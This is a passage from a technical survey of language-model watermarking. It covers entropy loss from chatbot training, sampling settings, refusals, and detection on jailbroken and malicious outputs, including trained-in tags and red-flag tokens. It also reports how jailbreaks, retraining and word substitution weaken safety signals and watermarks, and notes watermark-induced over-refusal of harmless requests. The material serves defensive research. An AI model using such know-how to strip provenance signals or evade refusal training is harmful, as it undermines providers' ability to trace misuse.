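Earlier schemes of this kind, such as SemStamp, turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They divide the space of embeddings into regions, use the key to label some of them green, and generate sentences until one lands in a green region. This works for stories, but all good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall into a single region. If that region is not green, the software must output either a bad translation or an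 unmarked one.

The new method, SeqMark, enlarges the small differences between good answers:

1. The model generates about 50 likely answers to the prompt.
2. The software averages their embeddings and subtracts the average from each one. This removes the meaning they share and leaves what distinguishes them.
3. It cuts the space of these differences into regions and uses the key to make some of them green.
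4. It generates answers until one falls in a green region.

For translations, the average similarity between the embeddings fell from 0.97 to 0.01, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The good answers then spread over both colours.

On MBPP, SeqMark flagged 86 percent of the watermarked programs, compared with 62 percent for SWEET and 31 percent for the green list. CodeLlama-7B solved 33.6 percent of the problems with SeqMark and 33.8 percent without a watermark, but only 15.0 percent with the green list. However, only 76 percent of the programs that SeqMark flagged were watermarked. If the test contained equal numbers of human and watermarked programs, the false positive rate was about 27 percent, and the same calculation gives 23 percent for translated sentences. False positives occur because any unwatermarked answer has a fixed chance of landing in a green region, and the detector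 makes only one observation per answer.

SeqMark is more convincing for a series of answers from the same source. In paragraphs of eight to ten translated sentences, it detected every watermarked text at a false positive rate of 1 percent, while SemStamp detected 30 percent and the green list detected 11 percent.

The detector has to regenerate the same sample answers, which requires the model and the original prompt. Le and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the average embedding from the prompt, but this lowered the F1 score on translation from 0.80 to 0.71. Using fewer samples saves time, and the benefit of adding more levelled off above about 20.

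### Which gains come from distortion

| Method | Average probabilities | Measured effect on answers | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSG | Changed, by more than with a random split at the same δ in the two-token example | No clear loss beyond that of the ordinary green list | Detector needs the model, ideally with the prompt |
| STA-1 | Unchanged | None on code | Weak signal |
| SimplexWater, HeavyWater | Unchanged unless tilted | Little or none | Generation about 30% slower |
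| TTMark | Unchanged | No loss found | Evaluates several continuations; pairs must line up |
| SeqMark | Not exactly preserved | Solved programs 33.6% instead of 33.8% | About 50 sample answers, again at detection |

HeavyWater and TTMark make better use of the available entropy because they gain signal without changing the average probabilities. SSG does this only in part, while STA-M and tilting get their extra signal mainly from distortion. SeqMark combines the entropy of a whole answer into one decision. That entropy is the sum of the average entropies of the answer's tokens, so SeqMark doesn't add any either.

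Even distortion-free methods make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, because a choice that depends on the key is no longer free to vary. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that watermarking removes part of each token's entropy, which OpenAI's textGrain treats as a budget.

They also prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A z-score of 4 corresponds to about 15 bits of evidence. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, even an ideal distortion-free scheme needs about 32 tokens on average to reach that. If the likely option has a probability of 99.9 percent, it needs about 1,300 tokens.

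## Measurements on safety-trained models, refusals, stock phrases and sampling settings

A watermark can be weak even if no one edits the text or manipulates the model. The model's training and sampling settings both limit its choice of words, and some answers, such as refusals, leave very little choice.

### How training narrows the choice of words

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot in two main stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and preference training adjusts it towards answers that people or other models have rated highly. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how much entropy these stages remove.

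They report a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is 2^H when the average entropy is H bits per token. It is 1 for text in which every token is fully determined and 2 for text in which every token is an even choice between two options. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from base models and chatbots in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories.

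The chatbots' branching factors were typically two to five times lower than those of the matching base models, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, which is a drop from 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. Even an ideal distortion-free scheme would need about 57 tokens at 0.26 bits each to collect the 15 bits of evidence that a z-score of 4 requires, compared with about 4 tokens at 3.6 bits each.

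In one series of openly released models, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and two common methods of preference training lowered it further, to about 2.17. Across both stages, entropy fell from 2.0 to 1.1 bits per token. If the watermark signal shrinks in proportion, a detector that counts every token needs roughly three times as much text. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another open model, preference training produced a larger drop than instruction tuning (25.6 against 14.9 percent).

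Entropy also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. This happened in both base models and chatbots, so chatbot training is not the only cause. The second half of a long answer may therefore add less watermark evidence than the first.

A few stock words can start the narrowing. In another experiment, a large base model wrote most of each answer, but a small chatbot supplied a single word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that chatbot training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the rest is predictable.

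The size of the effect depends on the task and the settings. On exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B had nearly the same branching factor as a base model (1.31) and as a chatbot (1.28), probably because the questions and the low temperature had already removed most of the choice. These models are also old, and developers have since changed how they train chatbots.

### Adding an ordinary AI-text detector

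If training has removed much of the watermark's signal, a provider can look for other evidence in the same text. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind combined watermark detectors with ordinary AI-text detectors, which look for signs of machine style. They had Gemma-7B-instruct and Mistral-7B-instruct answer thousands of user requests under several watermarking schemes, and compared the models' answers with human answers to the same requests.

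Their simplest combination is a cascade:

1. The software computes the watermark score, which is cheap, and flags the text if the score is high.
2. In a two-sided version, it clears the text if the score is very low.
3. It runs the slower AI-text detector on the remaining texts and follows its verdict.

For most of the watermarks, the cascade saved 20 to 40 percent of the computation needed to run the AI-text detector on every text. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each score, was more accurate than the cascade. The table shows its results for 100-token answers from Gemma. The AI-text detector here is RoBERTa, a small language model that Bahri and Wieting trained to recognise Gemma's answers. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when half the texts are human-written, so guessing gives 50 percent.

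| Watermark | Watermark alone | RoBERTa alone | Both, with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |

Combining the watermark with RoBERTa helped most on predictable answers. For the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 75 percent with the watermark alone to over 95 percent with both. RoBERTa's accuracy hardly depended on entropy, so it could compensate where the watermark was weakest.

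Some of this gain may come from a better decision threshold rather than from combining evidence, since Bahri and Wieting set the thresholds on one collection of questions and tested them on another. With δ = 0.5, the watermark alone was little better than guessing, yet adding it to RoBERTa appeared to improve accuracy by ten points. Adding it to a detector based on the model's token probabilities did not improve accuracy (91.4 percent with it, 91.5 without).

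The hybrid is also less useful as proof than a watermark alone. It is possible to calculate how likely a high watermark score is to arise by chance, but not a classifier's result, and the classifier's error rate can change with the subject or the writer. Style is also weaker evidence of which model wrote a text. When the unmarked texts came from Mistral instead of people, combining the Gumbel watermark with RoBERTa improved on the better of the two used alone by only 1.9 points.

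### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Most systems let the developer, and sometimes the user, restrict the random draw of tokens. A temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

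The table shows how each setting affects the Gumbel watermark, using the four weather words from the earlier example ("grey" 50 percent, "overcast" 30, "gloomy" 15, "cloudy" 5). The last column assumes that every token in the text is a choice like this one.

| Setting | Chance of "grey" | Entropy in bits | Average Gumbel score | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no other limit | 50% | 1.65 | 1.89 | 20 |
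| Top-p of 0.9 | 53% | 1.43 | 1.76 | 28 |
| Top-k of 2 | 62.5% | 0.95 | 1.48 | 69 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 1.17 | 1.63 | 41 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 93% | 0.40 | 1.22 | About 330 |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | No length is enough |

Hong and colleagues' version of the Gumbel method shows why lowering the temperature weakens the watermark. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature, adds random noise computed from the key, and picks the token with the highest total. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores but leaves the noise unchanged. At a temperature of 0.1, the noise makes the software pick "overcast" over "grey" only about six times in 1,000, and at 0 it never does. At 0, the choice of token has no randomness that a distortion-free watermark, including Gemini's and Claude's, could use to carry a signal.

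A green-list watermark can still work at a temperature of 0, because the software adds δ to the raw scores before it applies the temperature. With δ = 2, a green "overcast" or "gloomy" scores higher than a red "grey". The model produces a green word in seven of the eight colourings, or 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent at a temperature of 1. However, the watermark changes the answer in three of the eight colourings.

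Piet and colleagues found this difference in practice. The green list with a large bias (δ = 5) needed fewer tokens for detection than the Gumbel method on prose at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the Gumbel method was slightly better.

*Watermark under Fire* (2024) also found that temperature has only a small effect on most of the watermarks it covers. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 increased one green-list scheme's detection rate by about five percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The comparison leaves out two schemes that do not produce an explicit modified distribution, so it provides little evidence about the Gumbel method.

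Fernandez and colleagues measured a much steeper rise for the Gumbel method. They had Guanaco-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, answer 1,000 typical chatbot requests, and set the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000. The detection rate was 43 percent at a temperature of 0.8, 59 percent at 0.9, 71 percent at 1.0 and 80 percent at 1.1. Detection on code is even more sensitive to temperature. *TIDEmark* tested diffusion language models, which fill in a text's tokens in several passes instead of strictly from left to right. Detection on code rose from 9.6 percent at a temperature of 0.3 to 39.4 percent at 0.6, and detection on news summaries reached 78.0 percent at 0.6.

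Raising the temperature does not improve detection much if the model is already almost certain of the next token. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Llama models rewrote working Python programs with a Gumbel watermark, and the detector ran at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased detection among the 8-billion-parameter model's working programs from 3 to 29 percent, but reduced the share of programs that worked from 92 to 71 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model kept at least 90 percent of its programs working, but the detector found practically none of them at any temperature. The paper also reports very low entropy for the Gemma 3 models, even the smallest, when they rewrote passages from Dickens.

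*TextSeal* reports a more typical chatbot test of a two-key version of the Gumbel method. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 6,000 questions in five languages at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The answers averaged about 150 tokens. The detector found the watermark in 63.3 percent of the unedited answers at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

### Refusals

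Refusals combine several of these difficulties. They are often only a sentence or two long and tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train different models to decline in similar ways, so it is hard to tell from such a sentence which model wrote it.

The branching factors allow a rough estimate of the watermark signal in a 40-token refusal. Yang and colleagues found entropy as low as 0.26 bits per token at the start of some chatbot answers, about the same as a choice between two words with probabilities of 95.5 and 4.5 percent. If every token in the refusal had this entropy, the total would be 10.5 bits, less than the 15 needed for a z-score of 4 even with an ideal distortion-free watermark.

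Real watermarks would do worse. With the Gumbel method, each token would raise the expected total score by about 0.15, or 6 points over 40 tokens. The standard deviation for 40 unmarked tokens is 6.3, so the expected z-score is 0.9. For a green-list watermark with δ = 2, it would be about 0.8. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, either detector would find between 5 and 10 percent of such refusals.

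The estimate depends heavily on the refusal's wording. If every token were an even choice between two words, the expected z-score for the Gumbel method would be 3.2, and the detector would find about 70 percent of the refusals. A refusal that explains its reasons and suggests alternatives might come closer to this figure, especially if it is longer than 40 tokens. A sentence that the model always produces word for word would carry no signal. These figures are calculations, not measured detection rates. *TextSeal* counts refusals, but only to check whether the watermark made the model refuse more often.

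Missing the watermark in a refusal rarely matters in itself, because few people need to trace refusals. It matters in experiments that test watermarks on harmful prompts, because safety-trained models refuse many of them. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts and answers the other 40, and a detector finds the watermark in 7 percent of the refusals and 90 percent of the answers. The overall detection rate is then about 40 percent, and someone who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that harmful answers are hard to detect. Researchers therefore have to separate refusals from jailbroken answers before they compare detection rates.

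Watermarking can also change how often a model refuses. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested the green list and the Gumbel method on several chatbots at a temperature of 1. Their prompts included harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

The direction of the change depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini refused 14.2 percent more of the harmless requests with the green list and 43.5 percent more with the Gumbel method. Qwen2-7B refused 7.0 and 9.1 percent fewer, respectively, and gave more unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused about as many harmless requests as they did without a watermark. A simple comparison of marked and unmarked answers to harmful prompts can therefore mix up two effects, because the watermark may change both the detector's score and whether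 the model answers.

The Gumbel method may have changed refusals so much because it preserves the model's probabilities only on average over all keys, and a test with one key does not average over them. In a chat, the same formatting tokens usually come just before every answer. If the watermark uses only the last few tokens as context, the first word of every answer gets the same random numbers. A key that happens to favour "I" over "Sure" could then produce more refusals across the whole test. Verma and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that generating two to four watermarked answers and choosing the best with a separate scoring model largely undid the changes.

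The refusal counts in *TextSeal* show no such problem. GPT-OSS-20B refused 0.7 percent of the 6,000 questions with the watermark and 0.6 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But few of these ordinary questions gave the model any reason to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about borderline or harmful prompts.

### False alarms on formulaic text

Predictable text can also produce false alarms, because the standard test counts each repetition of a phrase as new evidence. If a form consists of phrases that each appear four times, any surplus of green tokens in a phrase is counted four times. The green count then varies twice as much between texts as the test assumes, which doubles the z-scores. A threshold of z = 4 therefore has the false positive rate expected at z = 2, which is 2.3 percent instead of about 3 in 100,000. If every phrase appears r times, the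 z-scores grow by a factor of √r.

Such repetition is common in code and lists, but it also occurs in literature. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai and colleagues cite Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats the line that Brutus is an honourable man. Longer contexts repeat less often, but they make the watermark more fragile. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that the standard test would be reliable only with contexts of far more than eight tokens.

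Their remedy counts each combination of context and token only once. This keeps more evidence than a stricter rule they tried, which skips any token whose context has already appeared. If a contract says "the tenant shall" and later "the tenant may", their rule counts both "shall" and "may", which have different random numbers. Cai and colleagues later proved that, for the Gumbel method and under certain assumptions about the model's probabilities, the best possible detector also discards repeated scores.

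*ByteMark* (2026) directly tests the benefit of counting each combination only once. Its watermark works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and the test covers human text from five collections. At a threshold of z = 2, the false positive rate should be 2.28 percent. When the detector counted every repeat, the rate was 5.1 percent on Chinese web text and 4.0 percent on German. Counting each combination once brought the scores close to what theory predicts.

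Stock text that many people use can cause false positives even when the detector leaves out repeats within a document. A standard paragraph has a fixed sequence of tokens, so it gets the same score under a given key, whoever wrote it. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, about one standard paragraph in 100 will score above the threshold by chance, and the detector will flag it for everyone who uses it. The only way to avoid this is to identify the paragraph and exclude it from scoring.

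A milder form of the problem affects all natural language. People use some word sequences far more than others, and a given key may make an unusually large share of the common ones green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a paper from Meta, therefore tried 50 keys for each watermark and tokenizer and kept the key whose results on unmarked text came closest to theory. It then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider could do the same before launching a watermark.

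The departure from theory can also lower the scores of unmarked text. Under *TANGO* (2026), a watermark for diffusion language models that marks tokens in pairs, natural web text has an average z-score of −0.46, compared with −0.07 for random tokens. The colours of nearby tokens in natural language are correlated, which the theory does not account for. The lower scores make false alarms rarer, but watermarked text would presumably need a stronger signal to reach the detection threshold.

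Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *BiMarker*, found that the green-token counts of watermarked and unwatermarked texts can deviate in the same direction. They had OPT-1.3B continue the openings of 500 news articles for 200 tokens each, using a weak green-list watermark, and compared each result with the article's real continuation. The test assumes that human text contains 100 green tokens in 200. Where the human continuation had fewer, the watermarked one tended to have fewer as well. The correlation was 0.7, but they calculated it from the averages of groups of texts, so the relationship between individual texts is probably weaker.

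Their remedy is to favour green tokens at about half the positions and red tokens at the rest. The detector counts the green tokens in each half and subtracts one count from the other. Suppose a 200-token human text on some subject would contain only 80 green tokens, 40 in each half. An ordinary watermark that adds 30 green tokens brings the total to 110, which gives a z-score of 1.4. If the watermark instead adds 15 green tokens to one half and removes 15 from the other, the counts are 55 and 25. The difference of 30 gives a z-score of 4.2, while the human text scores zero.

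The subtraction cancels a shortage or surplus of green tokens only if it is equal in both halves. Subtracting does not help with a standard paragraph, because the key and the words also determine which positions belong to which half. The paragraph therefore gets the same score every time, and if that score happens to be high enough, it triggers a false alarm for everyone who uses the paragraph.

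## Experiments on harmful and jailbroken outputs

A jailbreak changes a model's answer but not how the provider's software applies the watermark. The manipulated prompt affects only the next-token distribution, and the software then applies the key as usual. Nobody has to recognise the answer as harmful for it to be watermarked. How well the detector works still depends on the answer's length and entropy.

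Unlike a watermark added by the software that runs the model, safety training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompts can get around it, and further training can remove it. A watermark trained into the weights may have the same weakness. Developers of openly available models have few other options, however, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them with software that adds no watermark.

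Almost no studies have tested a standard watermark on jailbroken answers. The closest experiment used malicious code, which the models did not need a jailbreak to write. Most other experiments on harmful text examine signals that developers train into the model's weights.

### A standard watermark on malicious code

*MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 406 requests for malicious programs, based on documented cases and malware repositories on GitHub. It ran the requests on three code models with about 7 billion parameters each and limited each answer to 400 tokens.

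For comparison, they tested the standard green-list watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 2) on one of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, and detected it in 84.2 percent of cases. They give no false positive rate for this figure. It is close to the 84 percent that Lee and colleagues found for harmless Python classes of similar length, although the models and settings differed. The similarity fits the view that length and entropy affect detection more than the code's purpose does.

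MCGMark, their own watermark, also identifies the user:

1. The software converts the user's ID into a series of bits.
2. For each bit, it splits the vocabulary into two halves with the key. It takes the next token from one half for a 1 and from the other for a 0.
3. If one token is far more probable than the rest, the software allows it even from the wrong half and notes the error in a correction bit.
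4. It then writes the correction bits into the program in the same way, but without the exception for highly probable tokens.
5. It repeats the whole series for as long as the program continues.

Because so many tokens in code are forced, Ning and colleagues could rarely recover the ID without the correction bits. But these take up half of the 24 bits, leaving 12 for the ID, enough for only 4,096 users. Step 4 can also override a forced token and break the program. Ten developers who compared marked and unmarked programs identified the marked one 47.8 percent of the time, no better than guessing, but this does not show that the programs still worked.

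MCGMark fitted a complete watermark into 361 of DeepSeek-Coder's 406 answers, and the detector read 353 of them correctly, or 86.9 percent of all 406 answers. Of the 45 answers without a complete watermark, 17 were programs that were too short and three were refusals. The other 25 were programs with too many elements that MCGMark skips, such as comments and assignments. When the token limit rose to 2,048, 21 of those 25 programs had room for the watermark.

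MCGMark skips these elements, along with variable names, because an attacker can easily change them. Lee and colleagues found that names are also among the least constrained choices in a program, so this rule makes the watermark harder to remove but excludes some of the best places to put it.

A more serious problem is that the published detection procedure can lead to false accusations, because it can read 24 bits from any program with enough usable tokens, including one a person wrote. If the program has room for only one 24-bit series, the detector returns the resulting ID without a further check. If it has room for two, their IDs must match, which would happen by chance in about one in 4,096 unmarked programs. A provider would need a stricter rule before using such a result against a customer.

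Later work on code has moved towards tracing particular models or copies of them. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) aims to link vulnerable code to the model release that produced it, so that the provider can warn other users. According to its review, no earlier system has a large enough identifier, withstands realistic changes, and runs on an ordinary processor without training. *CLMTracing* (2025) builds a different identifier into each user's copy of a code model, so that the owner can trace a misused copy to its user.

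### A watermark for harmful text only

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained models to produce a green-list watermark only on a chosen subject or in a chosen language. Their main purpose was to let developers recognise their own models behind someone else's service, but they also tried harmful content as the subject. The training works as follows:

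1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. On texts from the chosen domain, the developer boosts the green tokens in the frozen copy's next-token distribution and trains the new model to match the result.
3. On all other texts, the training penalises the new model whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the frozen copy does.

The trained model then favours green tokens in that domain even when a user runs it with ordinary sampling software.

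For the harmful domain, the team trained Llama 3.2 1B with a strong bias (γ = 0.25, δ = 4) and used a jailbreak to obtain 200-token answers to 300 harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected the watermark in 50 percent of these answers and in less than 1 percent of the model's answers to ordinary requests. The jailbreak therefore did not remove the watermark.

The same model's watermark was detected much more often when a special token in the prompt switched it on. With the same bias and length, the detection rate on news-like text was over 95 percent. Possible reasons for the difference are that harmful answers have lower entropy than news, that the model did not always treat a request as harmful, and that some of the 300 answers were refusals.

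A rough calculation suggests that low entropy is not the whole explanation. A 200-token text passes the 1 percent threshold with about 64 green tokens, compared with 50 expected in unmarked text. A watermark applied during sampling with the same bias would produce this surplus if about 80 of the 200 tokens were choices between two equally likely words, which is an average entropy of 0.4 bits per token. Yang and colleagues measured about 1.1 bits per token in chatbots' stories. If harmful answers have even half the entropy of those stories, the detector would have found a sampling watermark of this strength in more than half of them.

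Gloaguen and colleagues also found that detecting a trained-in watermark took more answers in domains with lower entropy. In French, the domain of their main experiments, the watermark lowered the quality of the answers. An AI judge's average score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.90 to 4.82 out of 10, though accuracy on a French benchmark hardly changed. A developer would presumably mind this loss of quality less in harmful answers.

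Further training weakened the French watermark in each answer, but the team could still detect it by combining up to 1,000 answers. This method suits a developer who can send a suspicious service as many questions as necessary, but not an investigator who has only one harmful message. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, further training weakened a watermark trained into all of the model's output more than it weakened one limited to French.

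### Tags and red flags

Developers can also train a model to add a recognisable signal to harmful output without relying on a statistical pattern in its word choices. In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to put inconspicuous tags in phishing emails. They report detection accuracy of over 90 percent, and 85 percent for implicit tags. These figures are not comparable with detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

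A tag can work in a short, formulaic email because the model adds something it would not otherwise have written. But people who learn what the tag looks like can delete it, so Pang and colleagues rely on keeping the tags secret. They also designed the tags to survive further training, since they expect criminals to retrain a downloaded model, removing its safety training and any ordinary watermark in its weights.

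In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) instead alert the provider when an answer is harmful. They add a token with no ordinary meaning to the vocabulary and train the model to produce it at any point in a harmful answer. The training also keeps the rest of the answer, and all harmless answers, close to the original model's. The provider monitors the token's probability at every step and can stop the answer when it exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 or 1 percent depending on the model.

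Xhonneux and colleagues tested three models with 159 harmful requests. Almost none of the attacks an ordinary user could attempt produced a harmful answer without a refusal or a flag. The flag still worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens. Attacks that require access to the weights were more successful, especially against Mistral and Phi-3.5. The researchers do not recommend the method when users have that access, because people who run the model themselves can ignore the flag.

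The flag does not depend on entropy, so it could work even for a harmful answer in which every word was forced. But the provider removes it before the user sees the text, so it leaves no evidence for anyone who finds the text later. The flag could help a provider decide which answers to block or record, but tracing an answer that gets through still requires a watermark.

Both methods, like the watermark for harmful text, require the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A jailbreak that disguises a request might therefore suppress the signal as well as the refusal. The flag's results suggest that this is not inevitable, but they cover only the attacks tested. MCGMark avoids the problem by marking all code. Its developers point out that harmless code can also become part of malicious software.

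### How refusals distort the results

These experiments treat refusals in different ways, so their headline figures measure different things.

| Study | Signal | Main result | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | User ID added during sampling | 86.9% of 406 requests | Count as failures |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Green list trained into the weights | 50% of 300 answers, at 1% false positives | No separate count |
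| Xhonneux and colleagues | Red flag token trained into the weights | Nearly all of 159 requests, for ordinary users' attacks | Count as successes |

Refusals had little effect on the malicious code result, because only three of the failures were refusals. They could matter much more for the watermark on harmful text. If a quarter of the 300 answers were refusals and carried no watermark, the detection rate among the harmful answers would be about 66 percent instead of 50. For the red flag, the combined figure measures how well the provider is protected, but not how often the flag appears after a successful jailbreak.

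A clear test of a standard watermark would leave out refusals and compare harmful answers with harmless ones of the same length and type from the same model.

### How watermarks change safety behaviour

The watermark can also affect how many harmful answers there are to detect, as Verma and colleagues' refusal counts suggested. They also sent the models 3,819 harmful prompts from five collections. With the green list, some models gave up to 200 more unsafe answers on economic harm and 75 more on malware. Qwen2-7B's unsafe answers rose by 1.2 percent with the green list and 3.9 percent with the Gumbel method.

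Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with either the green-list or the Gumbel watermark, while the green list made Qwen2.5-14B more cautious. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the green list's effect on safety shrank as model size increased, while the Gumbel method's effect grew.

Verma and colleagues attribute the changes to the random colouring of words that matter for safety. If "dangerous" is red and a word that begins a harmful explanation is green, the bias can push a borderline answer towards compliance, while other colourings can push it towards refusal. The effect grew with the strength of the green-list bias and was clearest at temperatures above 0.6, so it is probably smaller in services that use a lower temperature.

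The proposed remedy, Alignment Resampling, is to generate several watermarked answers and choose the best. The expected improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Generating two answers doubles the computation, but the software can produce them in parallel.

Without modification, the Gumbel method produces the same answer every time for the same prompt and key. Verma and colleagues add a second random draw to fix this, so the method is no longer distortion-free. If one token has a probability of 90 percent and the only alternative has 10 percent, the alternative's probability rises to about 18 percent. This may not matter in conversation, but in code it could nearly double the risk of a wrong token.

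Resampling, which chooses between two answers, barely affected detection. On 1,024 chat prompts, the detector missed 6.5 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with the green-list watermark alone and 6.4 percent with resampling added, both at a false positive rate of 5.9 percent. Across three models and both watermarks, resampling changed the share of missed answers by at most 1.5 percentage points. These figures combine all the answers, so they do not show the detection rate for harmful ones.

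### What the kind of harmful answer implies

Without direct measurements, the best guide to how detectable a watermark is in a jailbroken answer is harmless text of the same kind. The estimates here are inferred from such text and assume that the jailbreak does not determine much of the answer's wording.

Watermarks should be easiest to detect in long free-form prose, such as a propaganda article or an abusive story, because the examples, their order and most of the phrasing can vary. A few hundred tokens will often be enough to detect a standard watermark, as they are for ordinary articles.

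A list of instructions leaves the model less choice of words. The names of materials, the quantities and the order of the steps are largely fixed, but the explanations between them are not. Suppose a quarter of the tokens are even choices between two words and the rest are forced. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 would be detectable in about a third of 400-token answers and three quarters of 1,000-token answers. It would be harder to detect in a terse list than in a wordier one with the same content.

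Malicious code probably resembles harmless code. The plain test is therefore likely to miss many short scripts but to do better on long programs.

Watermarks are hardest to detect in text that the user dictates for the model to repeat. Once the model starts copying, each token is almost certain, whether or not the text is harmful, so even an ideal distortion-free watermark may need more than 1,000 tokens to be detected. A user could therefore publish a short dictated statement as the model's own words, and the detector could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had produced it.

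## Tests of edited text and why low-entropy passages have less to lose

Most of the detection rates so far are for text exactly as the model wrote it. People usually change some of that text before they use it, to improve it or to hide where it came from. With most watermarks, each change removes more evidence than the changed word carried, because the detector uses every token to work out the random numbers for the tokens that follow.

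### How one edit spoils several tokens

Suppose a watermark uses the previous two tokens as context, and a model writes "The weather today was cold and overcast with a light wind". A user then changes "cold" to "chilly". The model did not generate "chilly", so that token's score is random. The next two tokens, "and" and "overcast", are still the model's own, but their scores also become random because the detector computes their random numbers from a context that contains "chilly". The token "with" keeps its evidence because its context is still "and overcast". Changing one word therefore destroys the evidence at three positions.

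In general, a token keeps its evidence only if it and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, where h is the length of the context. If a user replaces a share e of the tokens at random places, this gives:

surviving share of the signal ≈ (1 − e)^(h + 1)

| Context length h | 5% of tokens replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 86% | 73% | 42% |
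| 3 | 81% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 77% | 59% | 24% |

The top row describes a watermark with the same green list at every position. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proves that such a watermark tolerates twice as many edits as the standard green list, which uses one token of context. The formula gives the same ratio for light editing, because (1 − e)² is then about 1 − 2e. However, a short context makes the watermark less secret. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider can learn a green list that depends on a single token by observing which words follow that token less often than usual.

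The formula assumes that the edits are scattered. If a user rewrites only one sentence, the positions spoiled by each edit overlap, and the text loses little of its watermark outside that sentence. The formula also overstates the damage for schemes that take their random numbers from only one of several preceding tokens, since changing one of the others often has no effect.

### Detection after light editing

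OpenAI used 400-token passages to test how editing affects textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The detector found the watermark in 92 percent of the unedited passages, in 66 percent after synonyms replaced 10 percent of the words, and in 17 percent after synonyms replaced 25 percent, according to iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026). The target false positive rate was 1 percent, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

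Detection rates are a poor measure of how much signal is left because they depend on the threshold, but converting them to z-scores gives a rough estimate. A false positive rate of 1 percent corresponds to a threshold of z = 2.33. If the scores of watermarked passages have a standard deviation of 1, like those of unmarked text, a detection rate of 92 percent implies an average score of about 3.7, which is 1.4 above the threshold. The same calculation gives an average of about 2.7 after 10 percent of the words have changed and 1.4 after 25 percent, so roughly 73 and 37 percent of the signal remained.

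With a context of two tokens, the formula predicts 73 percent for light editing and 42 percent for heavier editing. With three tokens, it predicts 66 and 32 percent. The measured result for light editing almost exactly matches the two-token prediction, and the result for heavier editing falls between the two predictions. At both levels of editing, the loss is much larger than the share of words changed.

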